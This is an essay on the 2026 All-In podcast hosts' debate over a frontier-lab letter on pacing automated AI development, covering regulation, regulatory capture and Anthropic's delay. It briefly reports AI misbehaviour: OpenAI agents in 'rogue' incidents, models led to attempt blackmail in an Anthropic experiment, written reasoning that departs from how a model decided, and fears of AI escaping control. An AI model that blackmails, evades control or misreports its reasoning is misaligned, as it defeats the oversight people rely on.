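Friedberg accepts that people will need protection from AI, but he doesn't want the AI companies to decide what form it takes. He argued this on 31 July 2026, when the *All-In* hosts debated Pacing the Frontier, a letter signed by frontier-lab staff. Pacing the Frontier asked the US to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research used to develop their successors.

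The usual reason for involving governments is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and so does a country. Each might agree to slow down if it could check that the others were doing the same, for example by monitoring large clusters of AI chips, but nobody has a proven system for this. The signatories asked for help developing a way to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down. The episode's title, which includes the words "Frontier Labs: SLOW DOWN AI", blurs this distinction.

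According to StationLM, the hosts debated whether the letter came from sincere concern or was an attempt at regulatory capture. They also said the labs could slow down on their own but wouldn't.

### One Moses

Friedberg accused the lab leaders of "outrageous self-importance" and said no company should be humanity's one Moses. He expects defenders, such as the people who secure computer networks, to protect people together with regulators and open-source developers, as they have before.

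A single company can misjudge a danger or itself, and outsiders are more likely to notice. But the signatories wanted governments to get involved, and people who thought only they could guide AI safely might have asked to be left alone. Friedberg's complaint makes more sense if he expects the labs to write the rules that governments adopt. That could well happen, since the labs employ many of the people who understand the technology.

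Friedberg's own field has a precedent that supports the signatories' case. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists, headed by Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the biotechnology industry grew under those guidelines. Berg's group had an easier task, though, because nobody in 1974 expected to earn billions from gene splicing soon.

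### Do the lab leaders mean it?

Sacks was harsher about the labs than Friedberg. He listed five motives for the letter, including regulatory capture and hiding a duopoly. Friedberg thinks the labs' leaders sincerely believe that only they can guide the rules, which makes them vain but not dishonest.

Later evidence mostly supports Friedberg on this point. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry's race to build AI that could escape human control. His post drew more than 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune. Coxon wrote that the people building AI really do think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives tone this down for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted by the public television station TPT. This is one man's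 account of his colleagues, but he had just resigned, so he had little reason to promote the company.

The founders' finances are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a machine-made summary of the 21 August episode, mentions that Anthropic's seven co-founders had committed 80% of their shares to charity. People who rig a market to get rich don't usually give most of the money away. The worry on the show was that the gift would buy ideological influence, which is a different charge from greed.

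Sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture, however. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with the example of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. An AI rule could likewise have honest supporters and still protect the biggest labs. If every new model needs official approval, a start-up probably can't afford the compliance department that a company with billions in revenue can. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as California did in 2025 when it limited the heaviest duties in its frontier AI law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

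None of this settles whether the danger is real. A schemer could be right about it, and an honest person could be wrong.

### Two companies or many?

Sacks believes two companies are pulling ahead of everyone else in AI. Friedberg and Calacanis think AI capability is spreading, which fits Friedberg's belief in diffusion.

Sacks has the better case at the very top. *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), by 鲍, reports that in an October episode the hosts discussed leaked figures that put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Palihapitiya wanted the company to raise at least $250 billion at once, to secure enough computing power for the next three to five years. Very few companies could attempt that. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who joined Sacks, Palihapitiya and Calacanis for the episode in Friedberg's absence, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were a threat to whatever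 stocks people owned.

A month later, OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of AI ability and trailed it by three points on another (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Google also has new models and a lot of money, so "duopoly" is a slight exaggeration.

Friedberg and Calacanis are right about the level below the leading models, where open models follow not far behind. A few companies can hold the lead even as everything they built last year becomes widely available, so the two views are compatible.

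But each host's view fits badly with his politics. If only two companies matter, a government could arrange a slowdown more easily, because it would have only two companies to deal with. And if capability spreads as fast as Friedberg thinks, thousands of people could have any dangerous capabilities of today's best model within a year or so. Defenders would have to be ready by then, which gives them a reason to want the leading companies to go more slowly.

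### A regulator for AI

Over the summer the hosts also argued about a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. By mid-August the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal for a regulator of this kind. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discussed such a regulator in the legal publication Lawfare.

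In an All-In episode in July, Sacks listed five conditions such a body would have to meet to avoid regulatory capture. On 21 August he attacked the proposal. According to Shortform, he said it would really be a government agency that approved models before release, and that FINRA itself protects big banks from start-ups. He may have objected because the plan failed his conditions, not because he had changed his mind.

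Summify's 2026 summary under the same title mentions the alternative of copying the film industry, whose trade association rates films without reporting to the government. This would probably be quicker than a FINRA for AI, but it's a strange way to address regulatory capture, because the association belongs to the major studios and independent film-makers have long complained that its ratings favour the studios.

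Friedberg's main argument that day was that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps improving itself without human help, would make traditional oversight obsolete. He said a lab that achieved it could move to any lightly regulated country with chips, power and an internet connection. He wants to keep the most advanced labs in the United States, and he argued that heavy American rules would drive them abroad, leaving the country without their expertise or any control over them.

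This is a shift from July, when he counted regulators among the people who would keep everyone safe. If self-improving AI makes regulators' usual methods useless, defenders and open-source developers have to cope without regulators, and with systems that change faster than anyone can review them. In April he likened the fear of AI to the old fertiliser scare. By August he still opposed the people who wanted to slow AI down, but he described the technology much as they do.

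His conclusion doesn't follow easily from his premise, either. If labs can leave any country that regulates them, the obvious remedy is for countries to regulate together, and Pacing the Frontier had asked for international work. Friedberg could answer that China would never agree, or would agree and cheat. That's a serious objection, but better ways of checking compliance would help.

The threat to leave is also weaker than it sounds. A lab could move its researchers in a week, but it would need years to replace its data centres because it would struggle to find the chips and power. In the October episode, Horowitz relayed a forecast from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that the supply of computing equipment wouldn't return to normal before the end of 2028. The US government also controls exports of the most advanced chips.

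### Can the defenders keep up?

Palihapitiya's optimism was more practical. In the July debate he asked about cost, as he did about fusion, and he expected AI-written code to close security holes.

AI can already find and patch many such holes. Getting a patch onto every machine takes longer, because a hospital or a power company has to test it first, and some old equipment can't accept it at all. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to work out what was wrong. In November Mowshowitz described another weekly rise in computer failures. Most of the affected organisations denied suffering a cyberattack, and said instead that AI had overloaded their systems or that hurried patches had crashed them. Mowshowitz was sarcastic about these claims, but if the ones about patches were true, the rush to close security holes was itself causing failures.

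Good examples support Friedberg's appeal to the past. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, disabled several thousand of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks, and other countries later set up similar teams. The defenders learned from a failure that did limited damage, and they had years to prepare for the next major one.

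Defenders may have less time with AI. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system, at the new pace the models would improve in that time by about as much as they used to in eighteen months. Defenders can use the better models too, but the hospital's budget cycle would still take as long as before.

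The past is an even weaker guide to the danger that worried Coxon. Defenders can learn from a wave of fraud or a stolen database, but not much from a first failure that kills most of them. An AI system that resists control would also differ from a criminal with a new tool, because the defenders might be relying on that same system for help. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI has already disclosed a series of incidents in which its own agents misbehaved.

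Open models, the third part of Friedberg's answer, help both sides. Palihapitiya argued in August that outsiders can watch an open model reason and check its safety, while users of a closed model have to trust the company. He's right that access makes independent research much easier. However, the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take back the downloaded copy.

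### Anthropic slows down

The hosts' claim that the labs wouldn't slow down by themselves held for four months. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

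So the hosts were wrong about Anthropic, at least literally, but the delay may achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and its rivals had not promised to wait.

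A cynic could say that Anthropic gave up three days of progress for good publicity. But such a small loss also supports the signatories' case for international work, which depends on one company being unable to do much alone. Telling the labs to slow down by themselves might test their sincerity, but a lab that did so would hardly change the outcome.

### The hosts and the White House

The argument matters outside the podcast because of who the hosts are. Sacks is no longer AI czar, but he co-chairs PCAST, an advisory council with no power to make rules, where he and Friedberg serve with the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. In September, Palihapitiya was among the names circulating for a new AI czar post. Calacanis is the political outlier and often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation, though he shares the others' excitement about AI.

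*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) gives an example of how these ties can affect policy. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for it to consider reviewing frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that the 90 days planned for review was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan. Sacks has also endorsed a midterm campaign operation, worth more than $100 million, to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation.

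Basu's article for Axios is also critical of how the show treats AI risk. After Coxon's post, the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the uproar as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted his interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from Trump, who told a cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump listens to a range of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

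The hosts have some reasonable complaints about the people warning of disaster. Forlini, who has no evident stake in the show, criticised Coxon for frightening readers without telling them what to do. In August, Sacks cited an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had used more than 200 prompts to get AI models to attempt blackmail. He called the experiment contrived, and it was. Like a crash test, which is also contrived, it can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

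Sacks also mocked Amodei's May 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years, but the five years don't end until 2030. According to Summify, Amodei conceded that AI companies hadn't delivered on their promises but denied that his own message had been too negative.

The claim that doomers are turning the public against AI is harder to support. On 21 August the hosts blamed them for new limits on data centres in Texas and Pennsylvania. In the same episode, Calacanis and Palihapitiya said voters see data centres as a way for the rich to get richer. If so, fewer warnings from AI researchers wouldn't make data centres more popular.

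Basu reports a fear inside the labs that warnings about AI will come to sound like attacks on Trump, and that people will then judge the warnings by party. Friedberg's view of the lab leaders makes that slightly less likely. He thinks they are self-important and wrong about who should be in charge, but he also thinks they sincerely believe their warnings, so he doesn't consider the warnings a hoax.
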